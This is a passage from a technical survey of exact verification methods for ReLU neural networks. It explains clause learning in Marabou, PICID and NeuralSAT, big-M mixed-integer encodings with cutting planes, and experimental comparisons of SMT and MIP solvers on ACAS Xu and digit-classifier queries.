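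Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. A group that again included Katz and Barrett published version 2.0 in 2024. The encoding that Isac and colleagues describe gives each ReLU a third variable, a = h − z, which is never negative. A neuron is active if a = 0 and inactive if h = 0, so a split changes only the bounds, not the equations. The conditions a ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 hold before any split and are two sides of the triangle relaxation. According to Duong and colleagues, Marabou's 2021 and 2022 competition versions also added relaxations and further deduction to Reluplex, but still had no clause learning. Marabou can also divide a query into many smaller ones and solve them in parallel.

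### Reading clauses off a proof

PICID, Isac and colleagues' tool, runs Marabou as the theory solver under CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. PICID finds the phases responsible for a contradiction without solving an LP for each candidate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever linear equations and bounds contradict each other, some weighted sum of the equations proves it, and simplex can supply the weights. PICID checks which bounds this sum uses. If a bound came from a split, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause. If the solver derived the bound earlier, PICID traces that derivation back in the same way. Bounds from the query itself add nothing to the clause.

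In one of their examples, three inputs i1, i2 and i3 lie in [0, 1]. The network has z1 = i1 − i2 and z2 = 2·i2 + i3, its output is h2 − h1, and the query asks whether the output can be −2 or less. Suppose the solver has made neuron 1 active, so that h1 = i1 − i2. Whatever the phase of neuron 2, h2 is at least z2, so the output is at least

2·i2 + i3 − (i1 − i2) = 3·i2 + i3 − i1 ≥ −1.

This contradiction depends only on the phase of neuron 1, so the clause is "neuron 1 is inactive". The clause would be the same even if the solver had already split twenty other neurons.

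Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons. On unsatisfiable queries that all the compared tools solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Marabou's own proof format takes less time to write, and PICID was on average only 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as the version that uses it.

PICID did less well at finding counterexamples. Its speed on satisfiable queries ranged from 0.66 to 2.9 times that of the version with the same proof format. On networks that classify handwritten digits, it proved 209 queries unsatisfiable, compared with 165 for that version, but found only 25 counterexamples, compared with 36. This makes sense because a learned clause removes only cases without counterexamples. A solver has to deal with every such case to prove a property, but it may find a counterexample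 early if it tries the right phases first. PICID also differs from Marabou in its SAT engine and its rule for choosing splits, so clause learning may not account for all of the gain.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, the tool that Duong and colleagues introduced, combines clause learning with bound propagation. After each guess, its theory solver does the following:

1. It solves an LP that contains the constraints of the decided neurons and leaves out the open ones. If the LP has no solution, the current phases are contradictory.
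2. Otherwise, it uses LPs to narrow the range of each input.
3. It passes these ranges through the whole network by bound propagation, with a linear relaxation for each open neuron. If the resulting output limits exclude every bad output, there is again a contradiction.
4. If not, it fixes the phase of every open neuron whose limits now allow only one.

General SMT solvers often avoid searching for every implied phase this way because it takes too long. In NeuralSAT, bound propagation already provides the limits, and the last step added only about 4% to the running time on average.

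Duong and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a network with z1 = 1 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, z2 = x1 + x2 − 1 and y = h2 − h1 − 1. The input x1 lies in [−1, 1], x2 lies in [−2, 2], and the property is y ≤ 0.

The first bound is y ≤ 1, because h2 is at most 2 and h1 is at least 0. This doesn't settle the query, so NeuralSAT guesses that neuron 2 is inactive. The bound falls to −1, which rules out a counterexample, and NeuralSAT learns that neuron 2 must be active. Now x1 + x2 is at least 1, so x2 can't be negative. This raises z1 to at least 0.5, so neuron 1 must be active too. The bound on y falls only to 0.5, but with both phases known, the LP shows that y can't exceed 0. There is no guess left to undo, so the property holds. The search needed one guess and never tried both phases of neuron 1.

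NeuralSAT can also restart after processing 300 nodes or running for 50 seconds. It discards all its guesses and begins again with the neurons in a different order, but it keeps the learned clauses, which remain valid because they follow from the query itself. Duong and colleagues allowed three restarts per query in their experiments.

### How much learned clauses save

A learned clause is useful only if it rules out cases that the solver would otherwise search. If a contradiction depends on all 16 guesses along the current path, the clause rules out only the case that the solver has just finished, which ordinary branch and bound would never revisit either. A clause can save work if it has fewer literals than there are guesses on the path, or after a restart, when the search might reach the same combination of phases by a different route.

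Clauses over ReLU phases are long partly because bound propagation, unlike the weighted sum from an LP, gives a limit for a case without showing which phases were needed. The solver must then put every guess into the clause or do extra work to shorten it. Isac and colleagues report that earlier verifiers with clause learning either produced simple clauses or reran their solving procedures to shorten the clauses. Networks themselves can also require long clauses, because an output often sums small contributions from many neurons, and fixing the phases of a few may hardly change the bound.

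The 40 copies of the worked example from the previous section show how long clauses can become. They contain 80 neurons, and the triangle bound on the total starts at 120. To prove that the total stays below 80.5, the solver has to lower the bound by at least 40 in every case. Fixing two phases lowers it by at most 3, which happens when both neurons in a copy are inactive. If the solver uses only the triangles, the input region and the phases chosen so far, every contradiction therefore needs at least 27 phases. Each contradiction excludes at most one in 2^27 of the phase patterns, so excluding them all takes at least 2^27, or about 134 million, contradictions. Combining clauses doesn't reduce this number, because the resulting clause excludes only patterns that the original clauses already excluded. Clause learning might still do better than the tree, which has at least a trillion leaves,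 but the number of contradictions grows exponentially with the number of copies.

On the largest network in Duong and colleagues' study, which has 62,464 neurons, learned clauses averaged 16 literals. A clause of that length excludes 2^62,448 phase patterns, which they take as evidence that learning prunes a great deal. But closing any case after 16 splits excludes just as many patterns, and this is only one in 65,536 of the total. A 16-literal clause also forces a phase only after the current path has ruled out the other 15 literals, which may rarely happen in parts of the tree where the solver splits different neurons. A better measure would be how often learned clauses forced a phase and how many cases this saved.

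Their experiment with restarts comes closer to that. On 60 hard queries about image classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Restarts also cut the median number of guesses by 9%, even though the solver had to begin again several times. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would be little better than rerunning the tool with a different random seed. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, since both versions used clause learning. In the same study, α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier without clause learning, solved all 60 queries.

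It is also hard to tell from comparisons with Marabou how much clause learning adds. Duong and colleagues found that Marabou couldn't run on their larger networks, but its 2021 version proved slightly more properties than NeuralSAT on the two sets of smaller ones. Differences in the theory solver can easily outweigh the effect of learned clauses. On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues report that NeuralSAT proved 135 queries unsatisfiable, compared with 95 for PICID, or 110 when PICID ran on 16 cores. Both tools learn clauses, and PICID does more to keep them short. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's advantage to fast approximate methods, which PICID lacks because it is hard to write detailed proofs for them.

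Researchers disagree about how well clause learning suits the problem. *DeepCDCL* (2024) describes it as not yet well suited to neural network verification and proposes a framework to make it so. The verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses the same main components as NeuralSAT, including clause learning. NeuralSAT remains competitive, and Ladner and colleagues list it fourth among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

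## How mixed-integer programming handles ReLUs

A mixed-integer program (MIP) puts phases and arithmetic into one model, whereas most SMT solvers keep them in separate components. Each unstable neuron gets a 0/1 variable that records its phase, and linear constraints connect this variable to the neuron's values. Stable neurons need no 0/1 variable, because a single linear equation describes each one. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then searches for a solution.

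### The encoding

Let z again be a neuron's value before activation and h its output, and let l and u be bounds on z with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The fourth becomes z ≥ l, which already holds. If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. The third becomes z ≤ u, which also already holds. When z is exactly 0, both values of a are possible and both give h = 0.

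*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that these constraints are equivalent to h = ReLU(z), and that applying them to every neuron encodes the whole network exactly, provided all the bounds are valid. Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding, where M is a constant large enough to switch a constraint off; here the constants are u and −l. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that big-M is still the most widely used encoding for ReLU networks, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity.

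0/1 variables can encode other choices too. Tjeng and colleagues check robustness against all the wrong labels in one MIP, rather than in a separate query for each, by encoding the highest score among those labels. They first drop every wrong label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another wrong label. Each remaining wrong label gets a 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1.

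If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the MIP becomes an LP. For a given z and a, the largest possible h is then the smaller of u·a and z − l·(1 − a). The first expression rises with a and the second falls, so h is largest where they are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof and calls the result folklore. A MIP solver that uses the basic encoding therefore starts from the same bound as a search that uses the triangle relaxation, and setting a to 0 or 1 has the same effect as splitting on the neuron's phase.

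### Why the bounds must be finite and valid

When a = 1, the constraint h ≤ u·a must not exclude any true value of h, so u must be at least as large as every value z can take. Such a u may not exist if the input region is unbounded, so the translation that Sälzer and Lange discuss doesn't work for every query.

No set of linear constraints with 0/1 variables can describe ReLU for every real z. For an inactive neuron, the constraints would have to let z decrease without limit while h stays at 0. But if linear constraints allow endless movement in some direction from one point, they allow it from every point that satisfies them. We could therefore start at z = 1 and h = 1, lower z to 0 and leave h at 1, although ReLU(0) is 0. Most practical queries avoid this problem because pixel values and sensor readings have limited ranges.

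Bounds that are too narrow are worse than loose ones, because they make the verifier unsound. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) shows that any constant smaller than the true limit excludes a value the neuron can take. Suppose we set u = 0.9 for both neurons in the worked example. Then neither output could exceed 0.9, and the solver would certify that y stays below 1.9, although the true maximum is 2.

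### How the solver searches

A MIP solver uses branch and bound, with some extra steps before and during the search. If we ask it to maximise the output y, it works roughly as follows:

1. Presolve simplifies the model. The solver tightens the ranges of variables, removes redundant constraints and fixes any 0/1 variable that has only one possible value left.
2. The solver allows fractional values for the remaining 0/1 variables and solves the resulting LP, which gives an upper bound on y.
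3. It may add cutting planes, or cuts. As *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* defines them, these are linear inequalities that tighten the LP without excluding any solution in which the 0/1 variables have whole-number values.
4. It picks a 0/1 variable that is fractional in the LP solution and creates two cases, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1.
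5. It solves an LP for each case. It discards a case if the LP has no solution, or if the bound is no better than the best true solution found so far.

In the worked example, both neurons have bounds of −2 and 2, and the first LP gives y ≤ 3. One optimal solution is at x1 = x2 = 1. For neuron 1, z1 = 2, a1 = 1 and h1 = 2, which is correct. For neuron 2, z2 = 0, a2 = 1/2 and h2 = 1, but the true output is 0. Only a2 is fractional, so the solver branches on neuron 2. Setting a2 = 0 lowers the bound to 2. Setting a2 = 1 leaves the bound at 3, with an optimal solution at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where a1 = 1/2. Branching on a1 then gives two cases, each with a bound of 2. The tree has five nodes, like the one for phase splitting, but branches on the neurons in the opposite order.

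A solver can answer a verification query without finding the exact maximum. To decide whether y can reach 2.5, it can stop once all remaining upper bounds are below 2.5 or it finds an input whose true output is at least 2.5. If the threshold were 3.5, the first LP would answer the query without any branching. A solver that runs out of time can still report its best upper bound, which remains valid.

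The objective can also be something other than the network's output. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, minimise the distance between an image and a counterexample to find the smallest change that alters the label.

### What loose bounds do to the search

Suppose we give the solver bounds of −10 and 10 for both neurons in the worked example. These bounds are valid, so the encoding is still exact, but the upper edge of each triangle is now h ≤ z/2 + 5 instead of h ≤ z/2 + 1. The table shows the bound on y in each case if the solver branches on neuron 1 first and uses no cuts.

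| Case | Bounds of −2 and 2 | Bounds of −10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | 11 |
| z1 inactive | 2 | 6 |
| z1 active | 3 | 7 |
| z1 active, z2 active | 2 | 2 |
| z1 active, z2 inactive | 2 | 2 |
| z1 inactive, z2 active | not visited | 2 |
| z1 inactive, z2 inactive | not visited | 0 |

With the loose bounds, the solver can't settle any case until it has fixed the phases of both ReLUs, so it has to visit all seven nodes of the complete tree, including all four phase patterns.

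Presolve could repair this mistake, since x1 + x2 obviously can't exceed 2. Tight bounds are harder to find in deeper networks. Interval arithmetic calculates each neuron's range from the ranges in the layer before, as if all those neurons could reach their extremes at once, so the errors add up from layer to layer. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) find in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the resulting constants typically grow exponentially with depth.

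LPs can give tighter bounds because they take into account how neurons depend on each other. The solver minimises and maximises each neuron's value before activation, using the triangle relaxation for unstable neurons. Plate and colleagues tested this by using Gurobi to minimise the output of 1,080 small networks with two inputs and one to ten hidden layers. Some networks used ordinary ReLUs and others used ReLUs with capped output. On average, the tighter bounds roughly halved the width of the neurons' ranges and increased the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, it took a little over half as long with the tighter ones. But the number of problems it solved within 300 seconds hardly increased.

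The size of the constants relative to the neuron's true range matters more than their absolute size. Plate and colleagues also propose rescaling a trained network by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. This doesn't change the function the network computes, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). In one network with ten hidden layers, rescaling made the constants in the hidden layers about as small as solving LPs did. But rescaling shrinks the bounds and the neuron's true values by the same factor, so the triangle relaxation is exactly as loose as before. Any speedup would have to come from another effect, such as more accurate arithmetic.

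### Progressive bound tightening

Two LPs for every neuron can take longer than the search they are meant to shorten. Tjeng and colleagues save time by using LPs only for neurons whose phase is still open:

1. Calculate an upper bound on z with interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or less, the neuron is always inactive, so stop.
2. Calculate a lower bound in the same way. If it is 0 or more, the neuron is always active, so stop.
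3. If the neuron is still unstable, repeat both steps with LPs.

Tighter bounds would not improve the encoding of a stable neuron. The first hidden layer does not need LPs, because interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds there when the inputs vary independently.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the value of each part of their method by removing one part at a time. They used the network with 4,804 ReLUs trained to have tight LP bounds, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives averages per image.

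| Version | Seconds calculating bounds | Seconds searching | Total seconds | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| LPs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Bounds for the whole input space | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

Progressive tightening roughly halved the total time without making the search larger. Restricting the bounds to the region around each image saved far more, even though the third row leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent calculating bounds for the whole input space, which the solver could reuse for every image.

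The symmetric version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Three of the four earlier MIP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used this version. A neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 3 would then have bounds of −3 and 3, and the triangle's largest error would rise from about 0.1 to 1.5. Yet most of the extra time went into calculating bounds, not into the search, probably because a range from −M to M always contains 0. The encoding therefore treats even stable neurons as unstable, which makes every LP larger and looser.

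These results come from one network, whose training had already made its bounds unusually tight. The savings could be quite different on other networks.

### Why the basic encoding is loose

Like the triangle, the basic encoding is weakened by ignoring how z depends on the neuron's inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can matter.

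They take a neuron that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, and set the inputs alternately to γ and −γ. Then z = 0, so the true output is 0, but the basic relaxation allows an output of γ·n/2. Neuron 1 in the worked example is the case with n = 2 and γ = 1. At (1, −1), its true output is 0, but the triangle allows 1. With 784 inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the error would be 39.2.

A relaxation that took the inputs into account would have no error at such a point, because the point is a corner of the input box. No weighted average of other points in the box equals a corner, so the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's true behaviour allows only the true output there.

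#### Cuts for a single neuron

Anderson and colleagues describe this smallest region with a family of inequalities. Suppose z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, and each input xi lies between Li and Ui. Then h is at most b·a plus, for each input, either of these two terms:

- wi·(xi − Li·(1 − a))
- wi·Ui·a

If wi is negative, Li and Ui swap places. Each input can contribute either term, so a neuron with n inputs has 2^n inequalities.

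These inequalities are valid for both values of a. If a = 1, the terms become wi·xi and wi·Ui, both of which are at least wi·xi, so the total is at least z, the neuron's output. If a = 0, the terms become wi·(xi − Li) and 0, neither of which is negative, so the total is at least 0, which is now the neuron's output. Choosing the first term for every input gives h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), and choosing the second for every input gives h ≤ u·a. The basic encoding therefore contains only two of the 2^n inequalities.

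The family also contains the two inequalities we used in an earlier section to settle the worked example without splitting. For neuron 1, we choose the second term for x1, which is a, and the first for x2, which is x2 + 1 − a. Their sum is 1 + x2, which gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2. The same choice for neuron 2 gives the other inequality. These cuts use the ranges of the inputs, so they give the same result if we start with bounds of −10 and 10 on z1 and z2.

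A neuron that reads 784 pixels has 2^784 of these inequalities, far too many to put into a model. The solver instead starts with the basic encoding and adds an inequality only when the current LP solution violates it. To find the most violated one, it calculates both terms for each input and picks the smaller, which takes time proportional to the number of inputs. If the LP solution satisfies the resulting inequality, it satisfies the whole family.

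#### A larger model or more cuts

An older way to get an equally tight relaxation adds variables instead of cuts. This extended formulation divides the input vector x into two parts, x⁰ for the inactive phase and x¹ for the active phase. The constraints force x¹ to be 0 when a = 0 and x⁰ to be 0 when a = 1. The output is h = w·x¹ + b·a.

The extended formulation's drawback is its size, because it needs a separate copy of the inputs for each neuron. For 784 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, it needs 79,284 continuous variables, while the basic encoding needs 884. Plate and colleagues describe later formulations that group each neuron's inputs, which lets users choose a compromise between size and tightness.

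Anderson and colleagues compared the options on two small digit classifiers with the same layout and 692 ReLUs each. One was trained normally, and the other with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them towards 0. For each network, they checked 100 images against one randomly chosen wrong label, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and a 30-minute limit. The table gives times in seconds, averaged with a form of geometric mean.

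| Method | Ordinary training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic encoding with the new cuts | 174 | 9 |
| Basic encoding with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Extended formulation | 890 | 1,120 |
| Basic encoding without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |

Without any cuts, Gurobi finished none of the queries on the first network. With its own cuts, it still timed out on 79 of the 100. The new cuts made it about seven times as fast on average, even with Gurobi's own cuts switched off. The extended formulation has an equally tight relaxation for each neuron but was slower, which shows that a tighter LP helps only if the solver can still solve it quickly.

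Regularisation raised the share of provably stable ReLUs from 28% to 73%, and with the new cuts Gurobi solved every query on the second network in under two minutes.

#### Limits of single-neuron cuts

These cuts make the relaxation as tight as possible for each neuron, but not for the whole network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the LP can still mix incompatible phase patterns.

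The 11-ReLU network from the hardness proof shows the problem. For each variable, it contains the sum r = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which is 0 at x = 1/2. Each of these ReLUs has a single input, so the triangle is its tightest relaxation. The two triangles allow outputs of up to (1 − x)/2 and x/2, which add up to 1/2. If every input is 1/2, the relaxation therefore allows every r to be 1/2 and every clause term to be 0, so the output can reach its target of n/2 for any formula. Single-neuron cuts alone can't distinguish a satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one, so the solver has to branch or find cuts that involve several neurons.

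MIP solvers search for cuts that combine variables from different neurons, but *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* points out that, for large networks, the solver may not return any before the timeout.

### Where the size limit lies

Tjeng and colleagues' residual network was easy to verify despite its 107,496 ReLUs because its training had made the bounds tight. Networks without such training can be much harder to verify, even when they are far smaller.

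Liao and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, allowing changes of up to 0.026 per pixel. They used the basic encoding for all unstable neurons and gave Gurobi up to 10,000 seconds per image. Gurobi proved robustness for 40% of the images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Attacks found counterexamples for about 10%, so about half the images remained undecided. They conclude that, even with Gurobi, a full MIP generally doesn't give accurate bounds when there are hundreds of unstable neurons. They didn't test Anderson and colleagues' cuts, which might make MIP practical for more unstable neurons.

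#### Making only some variables whole

An alternative is a partial MIP, which uses 0/1 variables for only a few selected neurons and keeps the triangle relaxations for the rest. With K such variables, the solver searches at most 2^K phase patterns. Any bound it proves is valid for the real network, but the method is incomplete because the remaining relaxations may be too loose to decide the query.

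The method calculates bounds layer by layer, solving small partial MIPs for each neuron. For the network with five layers of 100 neurons, it uses about 48 true 0/1 variables per MIP for the second layer, fewer for each later one, and 14 to 17 for the output. Plate and colleagues had avoided MIPs for this purpose because solving a full one for every bound soon takes more time than the tighter bounds save. Partial MIPs are fast enough to be practical because they have few 0/1 variables.

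To choose which neurons to make exact, the method first solves one LP with triangles everywhere. It then compares each neuron's output in the LP solution with its true ReLU value, and scores the neuron by estimating how much the difference contributes to the bound. In the worked example, the solution at (1, 1) has no error for neuron 1 and an error of 1 for neuron 2. Liao and colleagues prove that making a single neuron exact can't improve the bound by more than its score, so making only neuron 1 exact can't help. But a positive score doesn't guarantee an improvement. Making only neuron 2 exact leaves the bound at 3, because the LP solution can move to (1, −1), where the error is in neuron 1 instead.

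On a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, choosing ReLUs by this score took about a sixth as many 0/1 variables as an older selection rule to reach the same accuracy. For a difficult query on the same network, partial MIPs gave better bounds than a full MIP at every time limit tested, up to 2,000 seconds. The full MIP would be more accurate if Gurobi could finish solving it, but it had too many variables to finish within these limits.

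Liao and colleagues use partial MIPs only for images that α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier, can't decide in a short first attempt. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, the MIPs reduced the share of undecided images from 57% to 13%, with an average total time of 46 seconds per image. On the convolutional network, they reduced it from 22% to 11%, but the average time was 417 seconds.

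## What comparisons between SMT and MIP show

The choice between SMT and MIP depends on how many cases each solver can discard on the queries at hand, and we can only find that out by experiment. The NP-completeness result doesn't determine which to use. Deciding whether a ReLU query has a counterexample and deciding whether a MIP has a solution are both NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for both. But two algorithms for the same problem can take very different times on the same instance. For the 40 copies of the worked example, phase splitting with triangles needs at least a trillion leaves, while the single-neuron cuts settle the query without branching.

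Some queries are too easy to show a difference between SMT and MIP, so a comparison based only on such queries is of little use. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives the MIP encoding of one such query, for a network with the same first layer as the worked example. The second layer computes h3 = ReLU(h1 + 3·h2) and h4 = ReLU(−h1 + 2·h2), the outputs are y1 = h3 and y2 = −2·h3 − h4, and the property is y1 ≥ y2. The MIP has three 0/1 variables, but a counterexample would need 3·h3 + h4 < 0, which is impossible because ReLU outputs are never negative. Reluplex and the basic MIP encoding both include the constraint h ≥ 0 for each ReLU output from the start, so either approach can prove the property without splitting into cases.

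### Two early results

In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave six solvers the same eight queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. For each query, the solver had to determine whether one output could reach a given value, and in all eight cases it could.

| Solver | Queries solved | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi (MIP) | 3 | 1 |
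| Yices (SMT) | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT (SMT) | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 and Z3 (SMT) | 0 | – |

On the three queries that Gurobi could solve without case splits, it was faster than Reluplex, which took 8, 2 and 7 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues reported the opposite result. For images of handwritten digits, they looked for the smallest pixel change that makes a network choose a given wrong label. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. When they defined the size of a change as the largest change to any one pixel, their MIP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

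### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding with the same very large constant M for every neuron, instead of separate bounds for each. With M = 1,000 in the worked example, the first LP would allow y to reach 1,001, whereas bounds of −2 and 2 limit it to 3. Unless presolve tightens the constants, the solver must fix both phases before it can discard anything, as it did with bounds of −10 and 10.

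But better constants don't reverse the result. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) used triangle relaxations to calculate separate bounds for every neuron and gave these bounds to Gurobi. Reluplex still solved more of the ACAS Xu queries.

The size of the input region can matter even more than the encoding. Katz and colleagues checked the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around five points. Around one of them, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for δ = 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. A box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long, a larger factor than the gap between the two tools on the digit networks.

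Yet MIP probably wasn't fast in the comparison with Reluplex because of a small region, since Tjeng and colleagues' search for the smallest change lets the altered image be any valid image. The networks in that comparison had only 40 or 60 ReLUs, so loose bounds probably mattered less than they would in an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Small regions do help explain how the same verifier could check robustness on a network with 107,496 ReLUs.

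The two tasks also require different kinds of answer. For the eight ACAS Xu queries, a solver only had to find any counterexample, and Reluplex's repairs can lead it to one without trying both phases of any neuron. Finding the smallest change requires both a counterexample and a proof that none is closer to the original image. A MIP solver can minimise the distance directly. Reluplex can only determine whether a counterexample exists for a given δ, so Katz and colleagues suggest a binary search over δ. Narrowing an interval of length 1 to about 0.001 takes ten queries, but these need not take ten times as long as one, because the hardest query can take up most of the total time. In the example above, all five values of δ together took 20,462 seconds, only 1.4 times as long as the hardest one.

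Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's times from a 2018 paper by Weng and others instead of running it themselves, so differences in hardware and settings may have contributed to the gap. Reluplex also uses the open-source solver GLPK, while the MIP verifier uses Gurobi. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with GLPK on their network with 4,804 ReLUs, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 36 seconds, and almost 4% of the images timed out. That was a different task from the search for the smallest change, but it suggests that a good part of the advantage may come from the quality of the solver rather than from MIP.

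The two results are therefore compatible. A MIP with uninformative constants did badly on medium-sized networks with few inputs, and a carefully built one did well on very small image classifiers.

### Both methods as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues argue that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound, the method that MIP solvers already use. They first turn each query into a minimization problem. In the worked example, an extra layer would compute 2.5 − y, and the property holds if the minimum of this output is positive. The minimum is 0.5, so the property holds by that margin. The search then splits the problem into cases, as a MIP solver does, and discards every case whose lower bound is above 0. It stops if it finds a counterexample, which is an input that makes the output 0 or less. If no cases remain, the property holds.

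Methods differ in how they choose a case, how they split it and how they calculate its bounds. The table compares three older approaches with BaBSB, the new method that did best on the ACAS Xu networks.

| Method | What it splits | How it chooses | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | phases | neurons that have needed many repairs | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u |
| Planet | phases | no stated preference | triangles |
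| MIP solver | 0/1 variables for phases | the solver's own rule | triangles, plus any cuts |
| BaBSB | input ranges | largest estimated improvement in the bound | triangles, recalculated for every case |

In this description, Reluplex bounds h above by the constant u instead of the triangle's sloping upper edge. In the worked example, this gives y ≤ 4, while the triangles give y ≤ 3. Planet also uses SMT techniques but has the tighter relaxation, so the difference does not come from being an SMT solver. The framework splits the choice between SMT and MIP into several smaller choices, and an experiment can change one of them at a time.

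### Experiments on the same queries

Bunel and colleagues ran each method on one processor core and allowed two hours per query. Reluplex did best among the older methods, solving 79.3% of the 188 ACAS Xu queries, but BaBSB solved the same share in about a hundredth of the time. The next table gives each method's average time per case on a subset of 20 queries, and the number of cases it could visit in two hours at that speed. MIPplanet is the MIP version with separate bounds for each neuron.

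| Method | Seconds per case | Cases in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 | 424,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 | 4,000 |

BaBSB was the slowest per case but solved the most queries, while the two methods that could visit the most cases both solved fewer than Reluplex. Speed per case is a poor way to choose between solvers, at least on these networks.

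Bunel and colleagues compared variants of their method to find out what made the difference. One variant, reluBaB, splits phases and uses triangles, as Planet does, but recalculates all neuron bounds after every split. It did significantly better than Planet. Splitting input ranges instead of phases changed little by itself, but choosing which range to split by its estimated effect on the bound, instead of always halving the longest range, reduced the number of cases about tenfold. The comparison with Planet isn't perfectly controlled, because Planet is written in C++ and uses GLPK, while the new methods are written in Python and use Gurobi. However, Planet was much faster per case, so its software can't easily explain why it did worse.

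The MIP solver Gurobi was much slower on the ACAS Xu queries with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from triangle relaxations. Symmetric bounds of −M and M also made it slower.

Results also depended on whether a query had a counterexample. Planet solved none of the satisfiable ACAS Xu queries, because it reports a counterexample only after fixing every phase. The new methods test random inputs in each case and solved most of these queries very quickly. A test set of only satisfiable queries, like the one in the 2017 comparison, can therefore favour a solver that is good at finding counterexamples over one that is good at proving properties.

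The ACAS Xu ranking does not fully hold on two other test sets. The first has 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most methods solved nearly all of these within about 10 seconds, and Reluplex, Planet and the MIP solver were extremely fast. The variant reluBaB was much slower, because its extra work on bounds took more time than it saved on these easy queries.

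The second set uses 27 queries on networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the width, the depth and the margin by which the property holds or fails. No method solved more than half of the queries. Running times followed similar trends for all methods, and small margins made queries much harder, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the query rather than the solver.

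### What the framework leaves out

In the framework, a solver discards a case only because of that case's own bound. With clause learning, a contradiction in one case can rule out another before the solver calculates any bound for it. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex and Planet analyse conflicts in this way, but treat it as an addition to the framework and don't test it separately. Their new methods don't use it and still did better on the ACAS Xu queries, so better bounds and splits helped more there than the conflict analysis in these two tools. Clause learning might still help a solver that already has good bounds.

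The framework also understates how much Reluplex can deduce. In the worked example, Reluplex settles the query by tightening bounds, without splitting. A relaxation with h ≤ u leaves y at 4, which wrongly suggests that Reluplex must split.

In a longer version of their paper, Bunel and colleagues extend the framework to ReluVal and Neurify, two verifiers that are neither SMT solvers nor general MIP solvers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang take the same view in their survey. They describe encodings for SMT and MIP solvers as early complete methods, and branch and bound with fast approximate bounds as the way to verify larger networks.

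### Choosing by task

MIP is the natural choice when the answer is a number, such as the smallest harmful change or the largest possible output. A MIP solver searches for the number directly, and if it runs out of time it can still report a valid bound. An SMT solver has to narrow down the number with a series of yes/no queries.

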